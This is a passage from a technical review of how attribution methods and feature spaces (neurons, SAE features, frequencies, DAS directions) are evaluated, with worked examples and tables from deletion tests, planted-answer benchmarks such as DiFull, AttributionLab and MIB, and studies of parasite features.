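| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Rotated features | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Suppose a study reports only A over neurons (0.45) and B over rotated features (0.15), which is better by 0.30. If we change the estimator first, the score gets 0.10 worse, and changing the features then improves it by 0.40. If we change the features first, the score gets 0.40 worse, and changing the estimator then improves it by 0.70. The total improvement is 0.30 either way, but the new features help in the first order and hurt in the second. The study would need all four cells to show that the two choices interact.

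Fel and colleagues ran eight estimators on NMF features at four depths of a ResNet-50. Concept deletion and insertion scores generally improved towards the output, and they conclude that importance estimates are more faithful in later layers. But changing the layer also changed the features, the reconstruction error and the amount of network left to explain. The result therefore supports using the last layer to score well on these tests, but is weaker evidence that the estimators themselves became more accurate.

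In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compare feature sets without a deletion test. They decomposed image representations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and counted the distinct text labels given to the features. SAE features received 5,363 labels, and PCA components received fewer than 500. The SAE had 30,000 features available, while PCA cannot have more components than the layer has activations, so the number of available features explains at least part of this gap too.

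### Why four estimators tie at the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible order for concept deletion and insertion at the penultimate layer. The rest of the network is linear there. If W contains the weights for one class and b is the bias, the class logit is

y = b + Σᵢ sᵢ, where sᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ·W)

As with the linear models in the previous section, removing feature i lowers y by sᵢ no matter which other features have been removed, so sorting the features by sᵢ gives the best deletion and insertion curves.

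Gradient times input, occlusion and IG from zero all return sᵢ exactly. The paper's formula for IG has a stray factor of ½, but this does not affect the order. RISE returns b + ½(Σⱼ sⱼ + sᵢ), which also increases with sᵢ. Any other estimator that produces the same order is equally good.

For example, suppose u = (1, 4, 1), the three features have weights vᵢ·W of 3, 2 and −5, and b = 4. The contributions are 3, 8 and −5, and the output is 10. The table gives deletion AUCs with outputs divided by 10. Sobol indices, which the concept method CRAFT uses, measure how much of the output's variance a feature accounts for under random masks.

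| Estimator | Scores | Order of removal | Output during deletion | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, IG, occlusion | 3, 8, −5 | 2, 1, 3 | 10, 2, −1, 4 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 8.5, 11, 4.5 | 2, 1, 3 | 10, 2, −1, 4 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 3, 2, −5 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 7, −1, 4 | 0.43 |
| Sobol indices | 0.09, 0.65, 0.26 | 2, 3, 1 | 10, 2, 7, 4 | 0.53 |

The gradient ignores how strongly each feature is present, and Sobol indices ignore whether its effect is positive or negative. Concept deletion can detect both errors, but it cannot distinguish between the four optimal estimators. Any benchmark gap between IG and occlusion at this layer is likely due to numerical error, ties or a difference in set-up. For RISE, mask sampling is another possible cause.

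Fel and colleagues then use NMF features with IG at the penultimate layer. Their theorem supports choosing IG over the gradient, but not over occlusion. It also doesn't support choosing NMF, because the proof works for any V, including one made of random directions.

The proof requires the output to be a logit. A class probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so removing a feature that supports a rival class more strongly than the target class can raise the target's probability while lowering its logit. Fel and colleagues stress that the result does not hold at earlier layers, where the effect of removing one feature can depend on which others remain.

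### Six orderings of SAE features in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues also tested estimators close to the output of CLIP, but there the estimators can give different results. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Dreyer and colleagues trained an SAE on the image representation after the last transformer block, with at most 64 features active at a time. A normalisation step and a linear projection come between that representation and the cosine, so the output is not linear in the features.

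They compared six orderings of the same SAE features on 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 images each and the class name as the text:

- activation times gradient, their proposed method
- the Logit Lens score, which is CLIP's output for an image representation made up of that feature alone
- activation times the Logit Lens score
- IG
- energy, which is the activation times the length of the feature's direction
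- a random order of the active features

They ran deletion with per-image scores and again with scores averaged over a set of images. They report that activation × gradient did best on both deletion and insertion. The table shows four of the other orderings.

| Ordering | Deletion AUC, range over both versions | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 16.85–17.74 | 23.14 |
| Logit Lens | 20.02 | 29.22 |
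| Energy | 19.20–21.47 | 19.55 |
| Random | 25.33–25.74 | 9.96 |

With the same features and model, Logit Lens does worse than IG on deletion but better on insertion. This is probably because normalisation removes the effect of a feature's strength when it is the only one present, so the output is its Logit Lens score. Logit Lens is therefore well suited to choosing the first feature to insert, when almost nothing else is present. Deletion starts with every feature present, where a strong feature matters more than a weak one pointing the same way.

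In a simplified example without the normalisation step, the text vector is (1, 0) and there are three features. The image vector is the sum of each feature's activation times its direction. This sum is (9, 12), so its cosine with the text vector is 0.6.

| Feature | Direction | Activation | Logit Lens | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Q | (0.8, 0.6) | 10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
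| R | (0, 1) | 6 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

Logit Lens ranks P first, and activation times gradient ranks Q first. Inserting P alone gives an output of 1, compared with 0.8 for Q, so Logit Lens makes the better first insertion. Deleting P lowers the output only from 0.6 to 0.55, but deleting Q lowers it to 0.16.

Dreyer and colleagues derive the relation between the two scores. When the normalisation step adds little bias, activation times gradient is approximately

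cⱼ(Lⱼ − y·cos(vⱼ, x))

where Lⱼ is the Logit Lens score, y is the current output and cⱼ grows with the feature's activation. Both vectors in the last term are taken after the projection. The term lowers the score of a feature that points the same way as the whole image vector, because adding more of it hardly turns that vector. The scores in the example sum to zero, since lengthening the image vector leaves its angle to the text unchanged. Activation times gradient can therefore rank features in CLIP, but its scores are not shares of the output.

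In one case study, Dreyer and colleagues tested learned features by editing images instead of deleting the features. Two of the most influential SAE features in a skin lesion classifier built on CLIP representations responded to red or pink colouring. When they added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9% and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, which fits a classifier that treats redness as evidence against melanoma. This check does not depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the activation, but it is only possible when someone can translate the feature into a change to the image.

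### Discovery scores and realised interventions

Researchers often choose SAE features in language models by scoring how their activations vary with a behaviour, and then intervene on the chosen features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests how well such scores predict the effects of these interventions. The interventions are steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, and ablation, which sets the feature to zero, as a deletion test does.

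A correlation can be misleading even with unlimited data. Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, are always equal and the output is F(a) = a₂. Regressing the output on a₁ gives a slope of 1, but changing a₁ alone has no effect. The function F(a) = a₁ would produce exactly the same data, but the effect of a₁ would then be 1. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts, the observations alone cannot determine the size or even the sign of its effect, unless we restrict the possible functions further.

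The model's gradient provides the missing information. For an edit Δ(H) to the activation H, their estimate of the average effect is

α = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

For ablation, this is the average of the feature's activation times the gradient along its direction, with the sign reversed. They compared it with the change implied by a linear probe, which regresses the output on the feature's score at the prompt's final token. The experiments used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital or doing simple addition.

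For very small steering steps, the gradient estimate matched the measured effect almost exactly, while the probe's coefficients were too large by a median factor of more than 100. A gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step, so the match mostly confirms that the gradient was computed correctly, and ablations and larger steps are harder tests.

The table shows how often each estimate correctly predicted the sign of the effect of ablating a single feature. The last three columns count the cases in which each score's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest measured response to steering at its maximum observed activation. FDFI is a statistical importance score that allows for dependence between features.

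| Model | Gradient, correct sign | Probe, correct sign | Gradient, top feature | Probe, top feature | FDFI, top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The probe's percentages look worse than guessing partly because the study counts a predicted effect of zero as a wrong sign. The probe predicts zero for any feature that never fires at the final token. Ablating that feature may still have an effect, because ablation also removes it at earlier tokens, which the probe does not read. Probes that averaged over tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

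The feature set is fixed for each model, so these differences come from the scores. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient, for every model and task. Their average effects were also larger than those of sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models, but smaller in Gemma-2-2B. When features were steered at five times their maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half the measured effect for most features. Gradient rankings are therefore good for shortlisting features, but the effects of large interventions need to be measured directly.

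### What happens to the unexplained remainder

Guo and colleagues leave the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct in place during every intervention. Fel and colleagues discard the corresponding part, because their test runs the network on uVᵀ alone. For one activation a with features z and decoder D, the two tests start from the same identity,

a = D(z) + r

where r is the remainder. One evaluates h(D(z) + r) as features disappear, and the other evaluates h(D(z)).

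The small model from the start of this report can serve as the later part of a network:

h(a) = 4a₁ + 5·max(0, a₂ + a₃ − 1) + 10a₄

At a = (1, 1, 1, 0.1), the output is 10. Suppose a featurizer has one feature for a₁ and another for a₂ but none for a₃ or a₄. The decoder then returns (1, 1, 0, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0, 1, 0.1). AUCs in the table use outputs divided by 10.

| Remainder | Removed first | Output during deletion | AUC |
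|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Feature 1 | 10, 6, 1 | 0.575 |
| Kept | Feature 2 | 10, 5, 1 | 0.525 |
| Dropped | Feature 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| Dropped | Feature 2 | 4, 4, 0 | 0.30 |

Dropping the remainder lowers the start of the curve from 10 to 4 and its end from 1 to 0. It also reverses the ranking, because feature 2 matters only in combination with a₃, which is in the remainder. Removing feature 2 first is better with the remainder, and removing feature 1 first is better without it.

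The treatment of the remainder also affects the estimators. IG gives the features scores of 4 and 5 when the remainder is held fixed, but 4 and 0 when it is computed on the decoder's output alone. Each version ranks the features better than the other when the test treats the remainder the same way. In a benchmark that mixes the two treatments, the resulting difference would be mistaken for a difference between estimators.

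At the penultimate layer, the remainder adds the same amount, r·W, to every point on the curve, so it cannot change the ranking or the best order. It does shift the curve's starting and ending values, which matters if the benchmark divides each curve by its own starting value.

A dropped remainder can be large. If the relative errors in the ResNet-50 table are ratios of vector lengths, the remainder's squared length is 29% to 44% of the activation's. For MobileNetV2, Fel and colleagues report errors of 0.73 to 0.84, which would be 53% to 71%. Squared length doesn't measure importance to the output, so it would help to report h(a) and h(D(z)) as well. In the example, they are 10 and 4, and removing only the remainder lowers the output by 6, more than removing either feature. A deletion curve that starts at 4 and falls quickly would not show that most of the output depends on something the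 featurizer missed.

Keeping the remainder also has drawbacks. A feature can appear unimportant because the remainder still contains a copy of its information, which the network may be able to use. The altered activation can also be unlike those the later layers normally receive, because the remainder originally occurred with features that have now been removed.

Features that are active on every input cause a related problem, because they behave like a constant. Suppose a linear output of 10 is the sum of 6 from an always-active feature and 3 and 1 from two features specific to the image. One estimator orders them 6, 1, 3 and another orders them 3, 6, 1. If the test can remove all three, the outputs are 10, 4, 3, 0 and 10, 7, 1, 0, and the first estimator scores better, with an AUC of 0.40 against 0.43 (lower is better). If the always-active feature stays in place, the outputs are 10, 9,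 6 and 10, 7, 6, and the second estimator scores better, with 0.75 against 0.85.

Including the always-active feature makes sense when asking what produces the whole output, but not when asking what distinguishes this input from others. Replacing removed features with their average values instead of zero has almost the same effect as leaving the always-active feature out, since a feature with a nearly constant value barely changes when set to its average.

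## Tests with a known answer that several spaces can share

Most of the scores discussed so far come from removing features, so they depend on what the test removes and what it substitutes. Researchers can instead plant the cause of an output themselves and compare an attribution with that cause. The same cause can also be described in more than one feature space.

For example, suppose a model measures the strength of one tone, which completes five cycles in a signal of N samples:

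f(x) = (2/N) Σₙ xₙ cos(2π·5n/N)

If the signal is exactly that tone, the output is 1. The tone's frequency contributes all of it in frequency space, while sample n contributes (2/N)·cos²(2π·5n/N) in time, which varies between zero and twice the average contribution. We can check frequency and time methods against these respective values without deleting anything.

The answer key needs its own justification, because a key can favour one family of methods, as OpenXAI's probably did in the comparison with GOAR.

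### Detecting four tones

Vielhaben and colleagues planted causes of this kind in the four-tone task described earlier. Each signal has 2,560 samples and is a sum of tones with fewer than 60 cycles, plus noise. The target tones have 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles, and each combination is a separate class. A small network with two hidden layers, trained on a million signals, reached 99.9% accuracy with weak noise and 99.7% with strong noise.

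The localisation score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the target tones K:

λ = Σ_{k∈K} Rₖ / Σ_{k: Rₖ>0} Rₖ

A perfect map scores 1. The table gives averages over 1,000 test signals. LRP, IG and gradient times input share a column because their scores were equal.

| Coordinates | LRP, IG, gradient × input, weak noise | Sensitivity, weak noise | LRP, IG, gradient × input, strong noise | Sensitivity, strong noise |
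|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window N/2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window N/4 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window N/10 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The three methods tie because the network is almost linear, so this task shows the effect of the coordinates but cannot rank the methods.

The scores fall as the window narrows because a shorter window has a lower frequency resolution. For a rectangular window of H samples, the amplitude at a distance of d cycles from a tone, relative to the peak, is approximately

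|sin(πdH/N) / (πdH/N)|

With a window a tenth as long as the signal, the amplitude five cycles from the tone's frequency is still 64% of the amplitude at that frequency, and it first reaches zero ten cycles away. The two lowest target tones are only eleven cycles apart. Only H/N of the tone's energy, or 10%, 25% and 50% for the three windows, stays at its exact frequency.

Suppose a network responds only to the target tones and each time-frequency coefficient controls a wave inside its own window. The slopes then spread over neighbouring frequencies as the signal does, and gradient times input would score only about H/N, even though it describes the network correctly. Sensitivity would blur too. But Vielhaben and colleagues' coefficients control waves that run through the whole signal, so the slopes do not spread. Sensitivity therefore stays at 0.51, and the other methods probably score above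 H/N for the same reason.

Comparing one method's score of 0.94 in frequency with another's 0.36 in time-frequency would therefore mostly measure the effect of the window. An answer key that also accepted frequencies too close for the window to separate would remove much of the window's effect on the scores.

The answer key also assumes that such an accurate network uses only the target tones, which its accuracy makes plausible but does not prove. Under strong noise, the score returns to its weak-noise level if the sum stops at 60 cycles, so the extra relevance counted as misplaced lies on frequencies that contain only noise. A network that responds slightly to noise would produce the same result, and the attribution would then be correct.

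The key also counts only the tones named in the label, although the absence of a tone helps determine the class too. Gradient times input gives an absent tone a score of zero, while sensitivity can give it a large score. Some of sensitivity's apparent errors may therefore correctly identify tones whose absence matters.

This task can't be used to compare frequency with time, because every sample contains part of each tone. An answer key for time points would accept all 2,560 samples, so even a random positive map would score 1. If the planted cause were a click, the time key would accept only a few samples, but the frequency key would accept every frequency. The test therefore favours the space in which the planted cause has a short description. A broader test could plant clicks, tones and short bursts in separate tasks and report a method's score on each.

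### Inputs that cannot affect the output

Another approach is to build a network in which some inputs provably have no effect. Rao and colleagues do this in their DiFull test, which uses the same 2 × 2 grids of photographs as their layer comparison. In an ordinary grid, the network can use features from any cell. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the score for the first breed may rise because of the second dog, and an attribution to the second dog would be correct.

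DiFull removes this possibility by disconnecting the cells:

1. Pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, so no filter overlaps two photographs.
2. Give each cell its own classification head, which receives only that cell's activations.
3. Attribute one head's class score over the whole grid.
4. Measure the share of positive attribution that falls in the connected cell.

Disconnecting a cell rules out its influence more reliably than deleting it, because the hole left by deletion can still affect the output. Placing photographs of the same class in two opposite corners also exposes methods that highlight everything resembling that class.

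Grad-CAM fails this check because it weights each channel by a gradient averaged over all positions. Suppose a channel has equal activations in the two same-class cells and none elsewhere. Its gradient is 1 throughout the connected cell and 0 in the other three, so the average is ¼. Grad-CAM weights both same-class cells by this ¼, so it scores 0.5. Gradient times activation multiplies the two values at each position and scores 1. Layer-CAM, a variant that does not average the gradients, also avoids the error.

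IG, gradient times input and the plain gradient localised almost perfectly at every depth. This follows from the construction, because the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero whatever the network's weights are. Occlusion also did well, though slightly less so at later layers, where its patches overlap neighbouring cells more. RISE did poorly because its random masks give some credit to irrelevant pixels that were visible alongside relevant ones.

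LRP also localised well, but this depends on how the network is written, because LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues show that an equivalent network can be constructed in which LRP assigns high relevance to disconnected pixels.

DiFull has no known correct attribution within the connected cell, so a random map confined to that cell would score 1. Rao and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient, so the test is best used to rule methods out.

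Several spaces can share this test if their features have a location. It works for pixels and positions in a hidden layer, and would also work for wavelets that fit inside one cell. A Fourier coefficient of the whole grid describes a wave that crosses all four photographs, so we cannot use DiFull to identify any such coefficient as irrelevant.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set every network weight by hand so that they also know which pixels matter within the relevant region. They first show that designing only the data is not enough. A network they trained on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a ground truth based on the data would have penalised a correct attribution.

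In their main environment, each image contains patches of several known colours on a fixed background, and the network reports which colour covers the most pixels. It identifies an integer colour value N with

I_N(v) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(v) − I_{>N}(v))

where I_{>i}(v) = ReLU(ReLU(v − i) − ReLU(v − i − 1)) is 1 for integers above i and 0 otherwise. A pixel matches a colour (R, G, B) when all three values match:

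C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Later layers add up the matches for each colour. Every patch pixel matters equally. Pixels of the target colour raise its probability, and pixels of the other colours lower it.

Zhang and colleagues score a map by its precision, the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and its recall, which measures how fully the map covers those pixels. They combine the two in an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5. The results depend heavily on each method's settings:

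- DeepSHAP finds the relevant pixels but often gives them the wrong sign.
- LIME passes or fails depending on the algorithm that divides the image into segments.
- IG and occlusion fail with a black baseline and pass with the background colour as the baseline.
- Grad-CAM passes for positive contributions, with a smoothed answer key to allow for its coarse map.

The improvement in IG comes partly from the choice of baseline. When the baseline is the background colour, background pixels score zero, so all of the attribution falls on the patches. If the answer key ignores signs, every patch pixel counts as relevant, and IG would have perfect precision even for a network with random weights. The separate scores for positive and negative pixels are more informative.

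Because the correct ranking of methods is known in this environment, Zhang and colleagues could also check the removal tests. They compared a version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours with one whose extra channels respond erratically to them, as a trained network does to off-distribution inputs. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking of methods and the ranking by F1 score for positive pixels. Sensitivity-N compares the summed scores of random sets of features with the effect of removing each set.

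| Removal test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Responds erratically |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Erratic responses make every test less accurate, and they leave insertion's ranking almost unrelated to the correct one. Insertion reaches only 0.42 even without erratic responses, so off-distribution inputs explain only part of the problem. We should expect some disagreement between F1 and insertion, because F1 depends on the size of the scores and insertion only on their order.

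Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails in such a simple environment is unreliable elsewhere. One failure disproves the claim that a method works on every network, but it is weaker evidence about trained networks because the colour detector is unusually sharp. On a straight path from the background (20, 20, 20) to the colour (255, 127, 0), the detector responds only in the last 1/362 of the path. IG with 50 evenly spaced steps could miss this response or greatly overestimate it. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so this numerical error would probably be smaller.

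### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The tests above compare a map with a known location, which has to be translated for each space. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), avoids this translation by checking the model's behaviour instead. It starts from a simple algorithm that a language model might use and picks one variable in it. Each featurizer gives a candidate location for that variable in the model, and the benchmark tests every candidate with the same swap between two inputs.

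Their example is addition with a carry. The base input is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The source input is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 but takes its carry from the source, it returns 32. The benchmark makes the corresponding swap in the language model:

1. Run the model on both inputs and record the hidden vectors h_b (base) and h_s (source).
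2. Convert both vectors to the featurizer's coordinates.
3. Replace the selected features of h_b with those of h_s.
4. Convert the result back to a hidden vector and finish running the model on the base input.
5. Check whether it gives the algorithm's answer, here 32.

The score is the percentage of input pairs for which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap. For features along orthogonal directions, the swap is

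h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

where P projects onto the selected directions.

A small example shows why the coordinates matter. Suppose two neurons store a carry c and another variable t as

h = c·(1, 1)/√2 + t·(1, −1)/√2

The base has c = 1 and t = 0, so h_b = (0.71, 0.71). The source has c = 0 and t = 1, so h_s = (0.71, −0.71). Swapping the first neuron changes nothing, and swapping the second, with or without the first, changes both variables, so no choice of neurons swaps the carry alone. Swapping along the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes only the carry, because it gives h′ = (0, 0), where c = 0 and t is still 0.

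The benchmark compares five ways of choosing the features:

- Neurons: a learned mask selects neurons.
- Principal components: a learned mask selects components.
- SAE features: a learned mask selects features from publicly available SAEs.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS): training finds new orthogonal directions that make the swap work as well as possible.
- Full vector: the swap replaces the whole hidden vector, as a control.

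The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns cover the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and about school science. The last column covers the continent of a city.

| Features | Position, colours | Position, science | Carry | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
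| Neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

DAS had the best average for every variable and model except the carry in Gemma-2-2B, where every method was at chance. Neurons beat SAE features on average in all 16 combinations of model and variable where the benchmark tested both.

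Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons as a unit of analysis, which fits their results. They also describe SAE features as consistently the worst option apart from the full vector. This overstates the result, because SAE features beat principal components on average for all six combinations of model and city attribute.

Although all the methods are scored the same way, DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the variable being tested, while the others can only select from existing features. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised features. DAS scores higher partly because its space is better and partly because it has more supervision. Neurons, principal components and SAE features can be compared more fairly, because all three use the same procedure to learn the mask.

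This design avoids the counting effect because a swap must also leave the model's answers about other attributes unchanged. For the city attributes, half of the questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one. Swapping the continent should change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" but not the answer to a question about the country's language. Swapping the full vector scores only 53% on average for the continent, because it swaps all the other attributes too.

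Replacing features with values from another real input also avoids an arbitrary baseline such as zero. The mixed vector can still be unlike those the later layers normally receive, because there may be no single input that produces that combination. For SAE features, the result also depends on how the test handles the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

Some variables are so easy that they don't distinguish between the methods. Swapping the full vector reached 100% at the best layer in both models on the science questions when the variable was the answer itself rather than its position. Late in the model, the vector at the last token largely determines the output, so copying the whole vector also copies the answer.

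A low score is harder to interpret here than in AttributionLab, because Mueller and colleagues know how the algorithm works but not whether the language model uses it. The weak results for the carry may mean that the features are poor, that the model stores the carry nonlinearly, or that it does not use a carry.

### More flexible featurizers

A community competition then invited new entries to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered this part, with two extensions of DAS. "Orthogonal" adds a simple nonlinearity (tanh) to the features, and "nonlinear" also adds a small neural network. The table compares them with DAS on Llama-3.1-8B.

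| Featurizer | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) |
| Orthogonal | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | 53 (65) |
| Nonlinear | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | not entered |

Both methods gained 8 to 12 points on average on the city attributes, but the orthogonal version gained nothing on the carry. The extra neural network barely helped there, although it raised the average for answer position in the colour questions by 3 to 4 points.

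Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featurizer may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. The warning draws on a proof by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that under reasonable assumptions any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map from hidden vectors to features can be arbitrarily complex.

If every input gives a different hidden vector, a flexible enough featurizer can act as a lookup table and pass the swap test on every pair, even if the model never computes a carry. It can label each vector with the correct carry and store everything else about the input in its other features. After a swap, its inverse can look up the answer that the algorithm would give and return a hidden vector that makes the model produce it.

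It is unclear how far this applies to the two entries. Arad and colleagues describe the extra neural network as active only during training. If the final featurizer does not contain it, the network may only have helped the search find better linear directions. Running the same search on an untrained model, or for a variable that the model's task does not require, would show how much of the score comes from the featurizer.

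The usual response is to limit featurizers to linear maps. This has some empirical support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. But the paper also notes that small recurrent networks learn nonlinear representations, so linear featurizers could miss real variables.

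Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also be misleading. They consider a model in which one direction distinguishes inputs by some property and another, unrelated direction controls the output. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the property changes the output even though the model never connects the two directions.

The carry example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden layer stores two numbers. The first, d, is 1 when the sum has a carry and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second, s, is the finished answer, which the model looked up from memory. Define two features

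z₁ = d, z₂ = s − 10d

For 17 + 25, d = 1 and s = 42, so z₂ = 32. Swapping in z₁ = 0 from 30 + 47 and converting back gives s = z₂ + 10z₁ = 32. The swap gives the carry algorithm's answer for this and every other pair, so the benchmark score would be 100% even though the model does not use a carry to find its answer.

Sutter and colleagues found such features in language models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. They conclude that matching an algorithm under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They acknowledge that Wu and colleagues hold an opposing view, that using directions the model normally ignores does not necessarily make an intervention wrong.

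In practice, rotations do not find every variable. For the carry in Llama, DAS reached only 65% at its best layer. Its scores therefore give some information, but a high score would still need support from other evidence.

Even exact agreement does not show which space is right. If a model passes the swap test, the same model written in other coordinates also passes once the featurizer is converted to those coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the low-level model represents each variable.

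### From built models to trained ones

A method's performance on a built model may not predict its performance on a trained one. The other half of MIB provides a rough check by testing methods that find a circuit, the set of connections a model uses for a task. Here, the task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

Mueller and colleagues trained one model, InterpBench, to use a known circuit, so they could score each method by how well it separated the circuit's connections from the rest. For ordinary trained models, they measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's behaviour. The table shows two methods and a random control. Edge activation patching measures each connection's effect directly, by replacing its signal with one from another input. IG estimates those effects from gradients.

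| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Edge activation patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the model with the known circuit, so anyone screening methods on that model would have rejected the best one for GPT-2. However, the two scores measure different things, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that patching may have scored poorly because it was slow, which forced them to use fewer examples. Patching also did much worse on Qwen-2.5 than on GPT-2, so rankings can change between ordinary trained models.

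AttributionLab is also limited to image tasks and networks made of convolutional and fully connected layers. Its findings about baselines may carry over to frequencies or SAE features, but Zhang and colleagues did not test either. A hand-set network that measures a tone, like the one at the start of this section, would provide a known answer in both time and frequency, but it would reveal little about how a trained audio network combines hundreds of tones.

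## Making scores from different spaces comparable

Tests with a planted answer cover only the planted causes. For an ordinary trained network, the deletion curve remains the main tool, and both of its axes depend on the feature space. The horizontal axis shows how much the test has removed, and the vertical axis shows the network's output, whose achievable range differs between spaces.

### How much to remove

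Most benchmarks set the removal budget as a share of features. That share is hard to interpret when a transform returns more coefficients than the input has values. The shearlet transform in ShearletX returns 49 coefficients for every pixel value. In a 256 × 256 colour image, 1% of the pixel values is 1,966, while 1% of the shearlet coefficients is 96,338, about half the number of pixel values in the whole image.

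Another option is to match signal energy. In an orthonormal basis, zeroing the coefficient zₖ removes energy zₖ², so the horizontal axis can show the share of ‖x‖² removed. This eliminates the counting effect in the earlier example, where the model outputs the signal's energy. Removing 30% of the energy lowers the output by 30% in any space, so the tone and the spike both have a deletion AUC of 0.5 over time points and over frequencies. But the AUC is 0.5 for every order of removal, so it no longer separates good rankings from bad ones on that model.

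Energy matching does not remove the direction effect. The table shows methods A and B again on f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 1), where x₂ has 20% of the energy and the rotated coordinate z₁ has 90%.

| Deletion space | Method | AUC by share of features | AUC by share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Pixels | B | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Rotated | A | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Rotated | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

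A still has the best score on pixels, and B still has the best score after the rotation. These two scores are now much closer, at 0.30 and 0.35 instead of 0.45 and 0.15.

An energy budget can also change which ranking is best. For f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ at (3, 1), the contributions are 3 and 2, so removing x₁ first scores better when the test counts features. But x₁ holds 90% of the energy, so on an energy axis removing x₁ first gives an AUC of 0.65, while removing x₂ first gives 0.35. Lower is better here, so the correct attribution gets the worse score. For a linear model, the best order on an energy axis ranks features by the fall in output per unit of energy, wₖzₖ/zₖ² = wₖ/zₖ. This favours weak features with steep slopes, so an energy budget suits a test of which small changes move the output most.

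The energies of individual coefficients add up to the total energy only in an orthonormal basis. For shearlets or learned features, a benchmark has to reconstruct the signal or activation from the altered coefficients and measure its squared distance from the original. There is no fixed conversion between energy at a hidden layer and energy in the input, so an energy budget can match changes to pixels with changes to frequencies, but not with changes to SAE features.

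### Scoring a mask by what it keeps

A third budget is the information that remains after masking, which requires a definition of information. Kolek and colleagues needed one because ShearletX produces a nearly binary mask, which does not rank the coefficients. They define a conciseness-preciseness (CP) score:

CP = retained class probability / retained image information

The numerator is the class probability after masking divided by the probability before. The denominator is also a ratio of masked to original, and they tried three measures for it:

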